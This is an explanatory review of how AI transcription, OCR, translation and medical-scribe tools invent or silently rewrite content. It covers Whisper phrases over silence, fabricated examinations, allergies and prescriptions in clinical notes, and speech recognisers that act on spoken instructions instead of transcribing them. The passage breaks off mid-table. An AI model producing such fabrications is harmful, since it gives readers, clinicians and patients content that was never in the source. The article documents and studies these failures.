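# Invented content in AI transcription, OCR, translation, image enhancement and autocomplete

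## How conversion tools came to generate their output

A conversion tool is software whose stated purpose is to change the form of an input while keeping its content. Speech recognition turns a recording into text. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into searchable text. Machine translation translates text from one language into another, and upscaling produces an image with more pixels than the original. Autocomplete fits this definition less well because it adds words by design, but people use it as a faster way to type what they already meant.

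Most of these tools now use generative models, which produce output piece by piece based on what is probable given the input and the training data. Such a model can add a sentence where a recording is silent, or correct the spelling mistakes in a scanned letter. A faithful output contains what the input contains, including its errors, and nothing else.

### From matching shapes to writing text

Hewlett-Packard developed Tesseract, an older OCR engine, between 1984 and 1994 and released it as open source in 2005. *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* (Smith, 2007) describes how it worked. The program traced the outlines of the marks on the page, grouped them into lines and words, and cut the words into characters. It then took 50 to 100 short segments from each character's outline, each with a position and an angle, and compared them with stored prototypes to find the letter that matched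 most closely.

Tesseract uses vocabulary only late in the process. For each way of dividing up a word, it finds the best string in six categories, including frequent words, dictionary words, numbers and the shape classifier's unaided choice. It multiplies each string's distance from the image by a constant for its category and keeps the string with the lowest result. A dictionary word can therefore be chosen over a non-word that matches the shapes a little better, though Smith describes the linguistic analysis as slight. Later versions replace the prototypes with a neural network. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading or Guessing?* that the task still tightly limits the length and alphabet of such a recogniser's output.

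Generative models work under much looser limits. In Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, an encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a series of numerical vectors, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every possible next token from the encoded sound and the tokens it has already written (*Distil-Whisper*, 2023). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". They also trained it with the transcript of the preceding segment as extra context, hoping that this would help with ambiguous sound. A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input, transcribes a page in the same way. Nothing in the procedure ties each word of the output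 to a particular mark or sound.

These models entered the tools over roughly a decade, starting with translation. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) cites papers from 2013 to 2015 for the neural networks that write one sequence from another, and Google Translate began moving to such a network in 2016. By that year researchers were also using generative networks to enlarge photographs, and learned reconstruction reached phone cameras and medical scanners in the late 2010s. Gmail started to offer whole phrases in 2018, and GitHub Copilot whole blocks of code in 2021. Whisper brought the approach into everyday transcription in 2022 and is still very widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) counts about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version alone. AI scribes, which record a medical consultation and draft the clinical note, became common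 from about 2023. The change is still under way in OCR, where *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes practitioners replacing traditional pipelines with vision-language models (VLMs).

### Evidence and prior

What these tools share is a way of weighing two things. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives the probability of an output in these terms:

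p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the fit, which is how likely this image or sound would be if the candidate output were correct. The second is the prior, which is how likely the model rates that output before it has any input, based on its training data. Yu and colleagues trace this split, the noisy channel model, to Claude Shannon in 1948, and *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the foundation of statistical speech recognition and language processing. Priors are not new, since older translation systems also had an explicit language model, usually one that counted short runs of words.

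Suppose a clearly printed page contains the typo "prbolem", an example Lee and colleagues use. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Candidate | Fit to the image | Prior | Fit × prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| prbolem | 0.9 | 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| problem | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

The page contains the misspelling "prbolem", and the evidence from the image favours that reading over "problem" by 90 to 1. But the prior odds, set before looking at the image, are 10,000 to 1 for "problem". The combined odds are about 111 to 1 for writing "problem" instead of what is printed.

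The typo "prbolem" would come out ahead only if the fit of the image to "problem" dropped from 0.01 to below 0.00009. With a weaker prior, under which "problem" is only ten times likelier than "prbolem", the same image gives odds of 9 to 1 for the typo. An engine like Tesseract is roughly in this second position, although it works with distances rather than probabilities.

Most current tools learn the left-hand side of the formula directly from pairs of inputs and outputs, without separating the two factors, so the prior ends up somewhere inside the network. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate it in *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning*. They took a trained speech recogniser, replaced the signal from the audio with a fixed vector fitted to the training transcripts, and left everything else unchanged. The result was a language model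 that could predict transcripts without any sound.

A prior can include odd patterns from the training data. Early versions of Whisper added speakers' names to transcripts, and the names were plausible but almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues traced this to internet transcripts, many of which name the speaker, although 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who that is. They removed the behaviour by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names. Yu and colleagues describe a more general weakness of training a model to predict the output directly from the input. During training, the words already written often predict the next word well enough by themselves, and the model then learns too little from the input.

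### What the prior is good for

Developers adopted these methods because they help with imperfect input, such as recordings with traffic noise and stained pages. A tool that factors in how likely each word is can often recover text that would be lost by matching sounds or shapes alone, much as human readers identify a letter more easily inside a word than on its own.

Liu and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence, because they held the recogniser fixed and changed only the language model. They measured word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct text. On a standard test of read English, one of their recognisers had an error rate of 10.35% by itself. Adding a language model trained on text of the same kind as the test lowered the rate to 8.75%. When they also subtracted their estimate of the recogniser's own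 prior, so that the added model's better prior could replace it, the rate fell to 6.88%.

Newer systems transcribe speech well even in bad acoustics. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared a recogniser with no language model (Wav2Vec2), three sizes of Whisper, and five recognisers built around a pretrained large language model. With heavy echo added to the recordings, the word error rate was 5.0% for the best recogniser built around a large language model, 8.4% for the largest Whisper and 35.0% for Wav2Vec2. The language prior cannot explain the whole gap, because Wav2Vec2 already had an error rate of 32% on the clean recordings and the systems were trained on very different data, a confound the study acknowledges.

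*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on damaged pages, using 175 documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship, mostly typewritten and scanned from microfilm. On the median page, the best vision-language model (VLM) got 1.72% of characters wrong, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best of the four traditional engines, and 11.86% for Tesseract. The VLM's average error rate was higher than docTR's, at 11.17% against 10.23%, because the VLM is usually much more accurate but occasionally fails badly on a whole page.

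### Filling a gap and overriding what is there

The prior can outweigh the evidence in two situations, and they call for different remedies.

One case in which the prior decides the output is a gap in the input, such as a pause in speech, a stain over a word, or a photograph too small to show eyelashes. If a smudge fits "prbolem" and "problem" equally well, the odds are those of the prior, 10,000 to 1 in favor of "problem". Zolkepli gives this explanation for why Whisper writes sentences over silence. Upscaling always involves a gap. An image enlarged four times in each direction has sixteen pixels for every one in the original, and many different large images would shrink to the same small one, so the original is not enough to determine which is right. Autocomplete is the extreme case, because the words it offers are not in the input at all.

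In the other situation, shown in the worked example, the evidence is legible but improbable. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, tested this with false equations assembled from recorded pen strokes, so they knew exactly which digits were on the page. Shown 37 × 9 = 533, a VLM with this fault writes 37 × 9 = 333, which is correct arithmetic but an incorrect transcription. When asked only for the first digit of the result, the same model reads a 5, so the digit was legible and the surrounding arithmetic changed the reading. All ten openly available VLMs in the study showed this effect.

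Overriding the text on the page does not always restore what the writer intended, either. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports a test in which DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM built for reading documents, turned "ayreadl" into "already", as a human proofreader would. But it turned "eepetadr", a scrambling of "repeated", into "expected", which was neither on the page nor in the original sentence.

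Here, hallucination means output content with no basis in the input, such as a sentence transcribed from silence. Silent rewriting means replacing legible input with a more probable version without notifying the reader. Usage in the literature varies. Gardella and colleagues apply "hallucination" to any plausible text that the image does not support or that it contradicts, which covers both, but they exclude ordinary misreadings, such as a "c" for an "e" on a poor scan.

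Gaps in the input and improbable words need different fixes. A better microphone or a sharper scan reduces the gaps, and a silence detector can keep a speech recogniser from running when nobody is talking, but these do little for "prbolem", which was already clear. The tool should leave a gap blank or mark it "illegible", and should reproduce an improbable word unchanged.

Whether a correction counts as a fault depends on what the reader needs. Someone searching old letters for a place name may prefer normalised spelling. A teacher marking the equation above needs the student's 533, and a historian working on the Uruguayan files needs what the official typed. A strong general-purpose model does not necessarily correct what it reads. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled English words in their test to their original spelling.

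### Fluent errors

Older tools often made more mistakes, but many of them were easy to spot. An OCR engine that misreads a letter tends to produce a string like "prohlem", which a spelling checker underlines and a reader notices. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out parts of their recordings, more than half of what Wav2Vec2 inserted was phonetic garble, which had no meaning but showed where the tool had failed.

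A prior reduces errors of that sort. Among candidates that fit the input about equally well, it selects the one that reads best, so most of the remaining wrong words are real words that make sense in context. Karamolegkou and colleagues found this pattern in editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic books, where VLMs' word substitutions were more often attested words than those of traditional recognisers. A spelling checker does not catch such an error, and neither does a reader who does not have the original at hand. Most people use a conversion tool to avoid going back to the original.

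Error rates do not help much here, since they count a garbled word like "prohlem" and a plausible but wrong word like "expected" as one error each. The tool usually doesn't flag low-confidence output either. In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the last stage of training, which rewards accuracy and so favors guessing over admitting that the text is unreadable. Some failures of generative models are obvious, though. The VLMs in the Greek and Arabic study sometimes repeated a phrase over and over or wrote Latin letters into Arabic lines.

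### Deterministic does not mean faithful

A tool is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. Determinism doesn't show that a tool is only converting its input, because a tool that invents content can be as deterministic as a photocopier.

A generative model assigns probabilities to possible tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At temperature one, it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In the worked example, a random draw between the two candidates would produce the correct output, "prbolem", about once in 112 runs. Greedy decoding is deterministic and would never produce it.

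The evidence from Whisper supports this. Zolkepli used greedy decoding throughout, and Whisper still produced words for recordings of empty rooms. The invented text comes from a set of recurring phrases that differs by language, such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli collected 40,891 of these phrases across 100 languages. Running the same file twice and comparing the transcripts would not expose them, because they would appear in both.

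Variation can be harmless. Two runs of a speech recogniser may place commas differently, or write "ten" in one transcript and "10" in the other, and both transcripts can be faithful to what the speaker said.

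## Speech transcription that adds words nobody said

A speech recogniser should return an empty transcript when nobody speaks, but OpenAI's Whisper often returns a sentence. Much of the research on this problem concerns Whisper because anyone can download and run it, but later work has found the same fault in other companies' recognisers.

### How Whisper gets from sound to text

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads anything shorter to that length. For each window, the decoder starts from a few special tokens that set the language and the task, then writes the transcript token by token from the encoded sound until it reaches an end-of-text token. If the result looks too improbable or too repetitive, the software tries again at a higher temperature. If the window seems to contain no speech, the software may discard the text.

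When a window of audio is silent, the decoder should output the end marker immediately. Zolkepli argues that the decoder is worst at stopping, because it was trained to write fluent text.

Whisper also learned some of the phrases it invents from its training data, 680,000 hours of internet audio whose transcripts nobody had checked by hand. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, explain that silence, noise or music in such recordings can be paired with unrelated text, and the model then learns to link the two. For example, it could easily learn "thanks for watching" from videos that end in music while the caption thanks the viewers.

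The final check for silence catches few of these phrases. By default, the software discards a window only if the estimated chance of no speech is above 60% and the average log-probability of the window's tokens is below −1 (a typical token probability under about 37%). Whisper often gives its hallucinations a high probability, so they pass the check. Aparin and colleagues ran almost 27,000 clips of noise and everyday sounds through Whisper large-v3, and the check let 86.9% of them through as speech.

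### Phrases that recur over noise

The hard part of studying hallucinations is telling them apart from mishearings. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using 301,317 recordings without speech, singing or music, so any word in a transcript had to be invented. Whisper large-v3 produced words for 40.3% of the recordings.

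Ten phrases accounted for more than half of the hallucinated outputs. "Thank you" made up 24.8% and "thanks for watching" another 10.3%. Less common phrases included a greeting to viewers of a video channel and a subtitling site's credit line, "subtitles by the amara org community".

The kind of sound made little difference, as animal, machine and natural sounds all produced hallucinations in roughly a third to a half of the files. Length mattered more. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 of the recordings to make clips of fixed lengths, Whisper wrote words for 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the 30-second clips. Changing a recording's length usually also changed the phrase Whisper invented.

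They also added noise before or after 80 clips of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. One second of noise caused almost no problems. With 30 seconds, 44.5% of the transcripts contained a phrase from their list or a passage repeated over and over, which researchers call looping.

### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is older but provides the best-known evidence from real speech. The researchers used interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They cut almost 40 hours of speech into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service in April and again in May 2023. They then checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts differed from each other and ran longer than what the person had said.

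Whisper added phrases or whole sentences to 187 segments, or 1.4%. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" in April, and directions for dipping sticks in egg wash in May. After an unfinished remark about Cinderella dancing with the prince, it added "Thank you for watching!" It turned a description of a boy and an umbrella into a passage about a "terror knife" and several killings.

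Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the hallucinated transcripts as harmful. Of all the hallucinated transcripts, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained false signs of authority, such as web links or a video presenter's sign-off.

Hallucinations affected 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. People with aphasia pause more, and 41% of their recorded time contained no speech, compared with 15% for the controls. But pauses explain only part of the pattern. Segments with hallucinations were 29% pause on average, compared with 26% for the others, and in a regression, segments with more words also had higher odds of a hallucination.

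The count is probably too low, because the method relied on differences between the April and May transcripts. It would have missed an invented stock phrase that appeared in both.

If each segment independently has a 1.4% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance of at least one in 100 segments is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. These segments averaged ten seconds, so 100 of them amount to about 17 minutes of speech. Practitioners' accounts from the time are consistent with this estimate. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that a researcher studying public meetings had found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts inspected. Another transcript named a non-existent drug, "hyperactivated antibiotics". Hospitals were already adopting Whisper-based tools at the time. These accounts are anecdotes, and Schellmann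 also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.

The 76% describes a version of Whisper from spring 2023, which OpenAI updated later that year, so it does not carry over to current tools. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 bad segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. The same segments had failed in 83% of the spring runs, so chance cannot account for the drop. They also reran 250 randomly chosen segments and found one new hallucination. That sample is too small to pin down the new overall rate, which could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

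The type of recording matters even more than the version. Zolkepli ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted two unmistakable faults, looping and transcribing words where a detector found no speech. The rate was 0.01% for carefully read speech, 0.39% for conference calls, 2.9% for meetings recorded from across the room and 54.7% for noisy YouTube clips. Failures also cluster in bad stretches of a recording, so the assumption that they are independent is doubtful.

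Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable hallucinations and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so a service that hallucinates on other audio could still have done well in this test.

### HALAS: seven recognisers on difficult speech

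In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers more evenly. Three came from Nvidia and four were versions of Whisper, including CrisperWhisper, which other developers had modified. The audio was 119 hours of English-language company earnings calls, with speakers from 27 countries, divided into 57,390 segments.

They ran all seven models on every segment and measured how much the transcripts differed. Large differences suggest difficult audio, so they selected the segments whose transcripts differed most. Two professional annotators listened to each one and marked any text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the sound, so a mishearing such as "this guy" for "the sky" did not count. The two agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a third annotator settled disputes. The dataset covers 3,611 files.

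| Model | Files with a hallucination | Word error rate | Share of hallucinations from its ten commonest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% | 48% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% | 59% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% | 66% |
| Canary-1B-Flash (Nvidia) | 30.4% | 110.5% | 34% |
| Canary-1B (Nvidia) | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44% |
| Parakeet-TDT v2 (Nvidia) | 33.7% | 42.9% | 83% |
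| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% | 53% |

These percentages are far higher than a user would see, because the files are among the hardest in the collection. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on 858 of them, so its rate across all 57,390 segments is at least 1.5%. Zolkepli's figure for the same calls is lower, at 0.39%, because it excludes words invented in the middle of speech.

On average, a model's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations. Most were short and ordinary, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you", and thirteen of them appeared in all seven models, so Nvidia's models insert stock phrases as Whisper does. Barański and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade severity. It rated more than a quarter of each model's hallucinations as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted what the speaker meant.

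Hallucinations can appear even in transcripts with a low word error rate, in some cases only 6.25%, or one wrong word in sixteen. Automatic detection is also weak. The best detector in *HALAS*, which uses values from three layers inside Whisper's decoder, found 59% of the hallucinations (recall), and 54% of its flags were right (precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 56.1%.

Members of the same group soon improved on this. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) reached about 62% on the same test files by tracking the decoder's internal values through the whole transcript. Also comparing the output with a correct transcript, which a user does not have, raised this to 68%. Whisper's own confidence values, which its built-in checks rely on, reached only 23.6%. The hallucinations that every method missed were nearly all single small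 words such as "was".

### Recognisers built on language models

Whisper's decoder learned to write from transcripts, but many newer recognisers instead use a large language model already trained on ordinary text. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) describes the whole field as moving this way. *Refining Pseudo-Audio Prompts with Speech-Text Alignment for Text-Only Domain Adaptation* (2026) sets out a common design. An encoder and a connecting network turn the sound into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The software joins these to a written instruction, and the model continues the sequence with the transcript. *Phoneme-First Prediction for LLM-Based Speech Recognition* (2026) gives a typical instruction: "Transcribe the previous audio to text."

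A recogniser built on a language model receives the recording and its instruction as one sequence, and only its training separates speech to transcribe from requests to carry out. It sometimes confuses the two. Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, describe recognisers that translate when a speaker says "please translate", instead of transcribing those words. They may also turn a sentence that mixes Chinese and English into one language. These translations are based on what was said, so they are closer to silent rewriting than to sentences invented where nobody spoke, but they still give the reader words the speaker never used. Kuang and colleagues collected failures like these from four recognisers. Because they selected cases where the recognisers failed, their test doesn't measure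 how often users encounter such errors.

The wording of the instruction can also matter. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten phrasings of the same transcription request. The error rate hardly changed for English, but for recordings of Chinese children it varied with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points.

On standard test recordings, recognisers of this type rarely hallucinate. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates of about 0.01% in English for six existing systems, and 0.3% to 1.8% where speakers mix languages. Poor audio raises the rate sharply. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B had low rates on parliamentary speeches but rates of up to 20% on noisy telephone calls.

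Some older designs tie the output more closely to the audio. A CTC recogniser assigns a piece of text, or a blank, to each short slice of audio. A transducer works similarly but also uses the text so far. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, ran one of each on 10,058 English recordings, most of them with added echo, noise or other distortion. They used a language model to check every transcript that differed greatly from the correct text, and identified one fluent fabrication from the CTC model and eight from the transducer. A sample of the remaining transcripts suggested perhaps 28 more from the transducer, bringing its total to roughly 0.4% of the recordings. In one fabrication, birds that "still look like a dinosaur" became things about "her" that look like "a diamond sword".

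Parakeet, which did poorly in *HALAS*, is also a transducer. The two results are compatible because *HALAS* used very difficult clips and its annotators counted even a single invented "you", while Sayed and colleagues counted only fluent text that was substantially off topic.

### Rates on commercial services

Tay and colleagues also tested paid services in a March 2026 benchmark. The table shows the services' hallucination rates on two sets of English clips. One set contains utterances of fewer than six words, and the other contains recordings that the researchers cut off in the middle of a sentence or word.

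| Recogniser | Short utterances | Cut-off recordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Transcribe (OpenAI) | 20.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 27.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 35.4% | 10.5% |
| Nova 2 (Deepgram) | 36.3% | 7.8% |
| Scribe V1 (ElevenLabs) | 38.5% | 10.9% |
| Whisper large-v3, for comparison | 21.4% | 7.7% |

These numbers come from a stress test. The short clips last 1.2 seconds on average, so the recogniser has almost no context. The measure relies on a language model's judgement and covers errors that change the meaning, so some of these cases are probably mishearings rather than invented words. Still, the audio was clear enough for people, whose error rate across the benchmark was 4.7%. The cut-off clips also show a danger specific to voice assistants. If the recording stops after "delete" and the recogniser outputs "delete all", the assistant may act on the longer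 command.

Pauses are still a problem for this generation of recognisers. Tay and colleagues inserted three to five bursts of noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between stretches of conversational English. The average word error rate of the seven recognisers they tested rose from 19.9% to 87.6%. In read speech, the same noise raised it only from about 4% to about 7%.

The services have changed since then. A comparison by Vals AI already includes Nova-3, Scribe v2 and GPT Live Transcribe, and Vals AI considers the transcription of dates, times and plain numbers effectively solved. The newest versions may therefore perform better than the figures in the table.

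### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to run a speech detector first and transcribe only the parts that contain a voice. Barański and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study, on speech with noise added before or after it. A detector called Silero cut the share of transcripts with a detected hallucination from 21% to 0.2%, and the word error rate from 105% to 8%. An older detector, WebRTC, reduced the share only to 12.5%. A detector that cuts a speaker off too early creates the incomplete recordings that lead to invented endings. Detectors also cannot prevent hallucinations in the middle of speech, like many of those in *HALAS*.

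Developers can also delete stock phrases from the finished transcript. Combined with Silero and the removal of loops, this reduced the word error rate to 6.5%. Barański and colleagues left "thank you" off their list, although it was the most frequent hallucination, because people do say it. Zolkepli warns that some of the popular software for running Whisper on servers omits Whisper's built-in thresholds, leaving only the model's own behaviour to prevent hallucinations.

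Developers can change that behaviour by training the model a little further (fine-tuning) on recordings of silence and noise, with an empty transcript as the correct answer. Zolkepli examined a Malaysian version of Whisper Turbo whose training included such recordings. It produced words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original. But it also transcribed only 41% of stock phrases that someone actually spoke, down from 68%, and it left out repeated speech altogether in 58% of the clips that tested for it. Its specialisation in Malay may explain some of the loss, but Zolkepli saw a similar drop in new experiments with Whisper large-v3.

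Zolkepli added synthetic recordings in which a voice says "thank you for watching" and similar phrases, so that the model would learn when to write them. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, though there were only 42 such clips. On a harder set of real recordings without speech, the rate fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. The starting rate was so high because Zolkepli had selected recordings that caused failures. The model also recognised 83% of the phrases when they were spoken, up from 70%. But its word error rate in English rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

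A narrower form of fine-tuning reduces transcription accuracy less. Calm-Whisper, which Aparin and colleagues used for comparison, retrains only the few decoder components that contribute most to hallucinations. It reduced the hallucination rate on a set of city sounds from 96% to 15.5%, while the word error rate on clear English rose from 2.1% to 2.2%.

Aparin and colleagues changed the model's internal values during transcription, a method called steering, without changing its weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those values down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found the features that best predicted hallucinations and shifted them away from the values associated with hallucination. Steering at two layers reduced the hallucination rate on their full set of non-speech clips from 86.9% to 27.3%. But the word error rate on clear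 English recordings rose from 2.1% to 3.7%, and the character error rate on one Chinese test rose from 9% to 60%. They attribute part of the damage to the autoencoder, which had not been trained on Chinese speech.

For recognisers built on language models, Kuang and colleagues propose acoustic reranking. At each step, the software keeps only the tokens that the model rates at least 55% as probable as its first choice, then picks the one that best matches the sound. The method requires no training and changed accuracy on ordinary speech by at most about 0.15 percentage points. It removed between 39% and 57% of the detected failures, depending on the recogniser. Of 3,997 cases that Kuang and colleagues compared with the correct text, 28.8% became faithful transcripts and 52% became ordinary recognition errors.

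## Medical notes and police reports written from recordings

An AI scribe processes a recorded consultation in two generative steps. Speech recognition produces a transcript, with the faults already described, and a language model then writes a clinical note from it. The transcript may contain twenty minutes of symptoms, small talk and unfinished questions. The note is much shorter and has fixed headings, which in the common SOAP format are subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician observes or measures), assessment and plan.

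### Copying speech and composing a note

An AI scribe transcribes what people say, and a language model then composes a note by selecting the relevant remarks, putting them into medical language and filing each one under a heading. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* gives an example in which the question "could you hear any voices?" led to the entry "denied auditory hallucinations", which preserved the meaning. It also reports a note that described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not.

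Headings can also lead a language model to invent content. Clinical notes normally list findings under "physical examination", so the model is biased towards writing some there, even if nobody examined the patient.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes errors in both speech recognition and note writing at one Dutch-language clinic. Speech recognition turned the drug name pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means "plant care". In another draft, after a patient had described their history of cancer, the AI scribe added advice to continue chemotherapy, a decision that is not a cardiologist's to make.

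How much an AI scribe should infer is disputed. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that writing a note requires interpretation, so reviewers should not count every statement missing from the transcript as a hallucination. They work for a company that sells documentation software. When they accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported, the rate of flagged hallucinations on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. But a later reader cannot tell whether the software or the doctor made an inference. Australia's medicines regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes.

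### The Ontario procurement tests

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose the AI scribes it recommends. Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, approved 20 products for health-care providers to buy. During the bidding, it gave every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The auditor reviewed the evaluators' comments, which described at least one type of error for every approved product.

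| Error in the notes | Approved products |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missing details about the patient's mental health, in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missing details about the patient's mental health, in both tests | 6 of 20 |

The audit's chart shows only the 6 under incomplete information, and the 17 appears in the text. The fabrications included therapy referrals and blood test orders that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. They also included the statement "no masses found", although the speakers had not discussed this. A later doctor could read that as an examination result.

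The counts show how many products failed at least once in two notes, which is not an error rate. They may also make the products look more accurate than they are. Vendors generated the notes on their own premises, without a live demonstration, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. They had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes.

Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. A product needed 371 points for approval but had no minimum for accuracy, so it could score zero on accuracy and still be approved. The 20 approved products averaged 12 out of 20 on accuracy. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy more weight but agreed to set minimum scores.

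In a Canadian Press story carried by CJME in May 2026, Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that the errors had arisen only in testing and that doctors always review the notes. Crawford is right that the audit does not document an error in a real patient's record. But the province went on to approve the products that made the errors in testing, and the audit describes no later test showing that the vendors had fixed them.

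Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe in Alberta, raised a better objection. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) quotes him as saying that the tests date from 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since.

### Three scribes on the same consultations

A more recent test still found invented content. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. The consultations were 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American visits, and 40 scenarios written by the team.

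Fox and colleagues then searched the notes with AI models. In twelve passes over each note, the models flagged 13,678 possible errors, and a filter for importance left 5,898. Two models from different companies checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if they defensibly could. A third model settled disagreements. The 618 remaining findings amount to roughly 265 distinct errors in 177 notes (31.3%), because the models often flagged the same error in several passes.

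| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| A clinician on the telephone says they cannot examine the patient | An examination section describing the patient's rash |
| The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | An aspirin allergy |
| The patient's name is inaudible | "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, as the name |
| The patient takes ibuprofen for cramps | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
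| The patient still has to book a heart tracing (ECG) | An ECG performed that day |
| The clinician offers a choice of two antibiotics | Two prescriptions issued |
| The clinician suggests a thumb splint, then at once chooses an arm brace instead | The thumb splint applied |

In the top three rows, the software filled gaps with something plausible. In the other four, the note differed from what was actually said. The aspirin allergy error could be especially harmful because the patient had chest pain, and doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack.

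The researchers could not place the thumb splint error in the published classifications of scribe errors. The splint did come up in the consultation, so it was not wholly invented, but the scribes recorded a suggestion that the clinician had withdrawn as if it were the final decision. All the examples come from two products' notes on this one consultation, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

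Some of the inventions depend on the test conditions. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex. Two of them turned "yesterday" into a calendar date, which is reasonable if the software knows the date of the visit. Without invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. Most of the affected notes therefore had other problems too, though the figure doesn't predict the error rate in clinics with linked records.

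Scribe A received written transcripts through a programming interface, so it did not have to recognise speech. Even so, 21.3% of its notes contained a verified error, which means that writing the note can introduce errors on its own. Its most common error was leaving out a diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. Scribes B and C worked from audio, and their rates were 40.4% and 42.3%. Speech recognition errors may explain part of the difference, but the products and their note formats also differ.

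### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the standard of review by comparing four ways of judging 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes. The lenient instruction was to count as an error anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
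|---|---|---|
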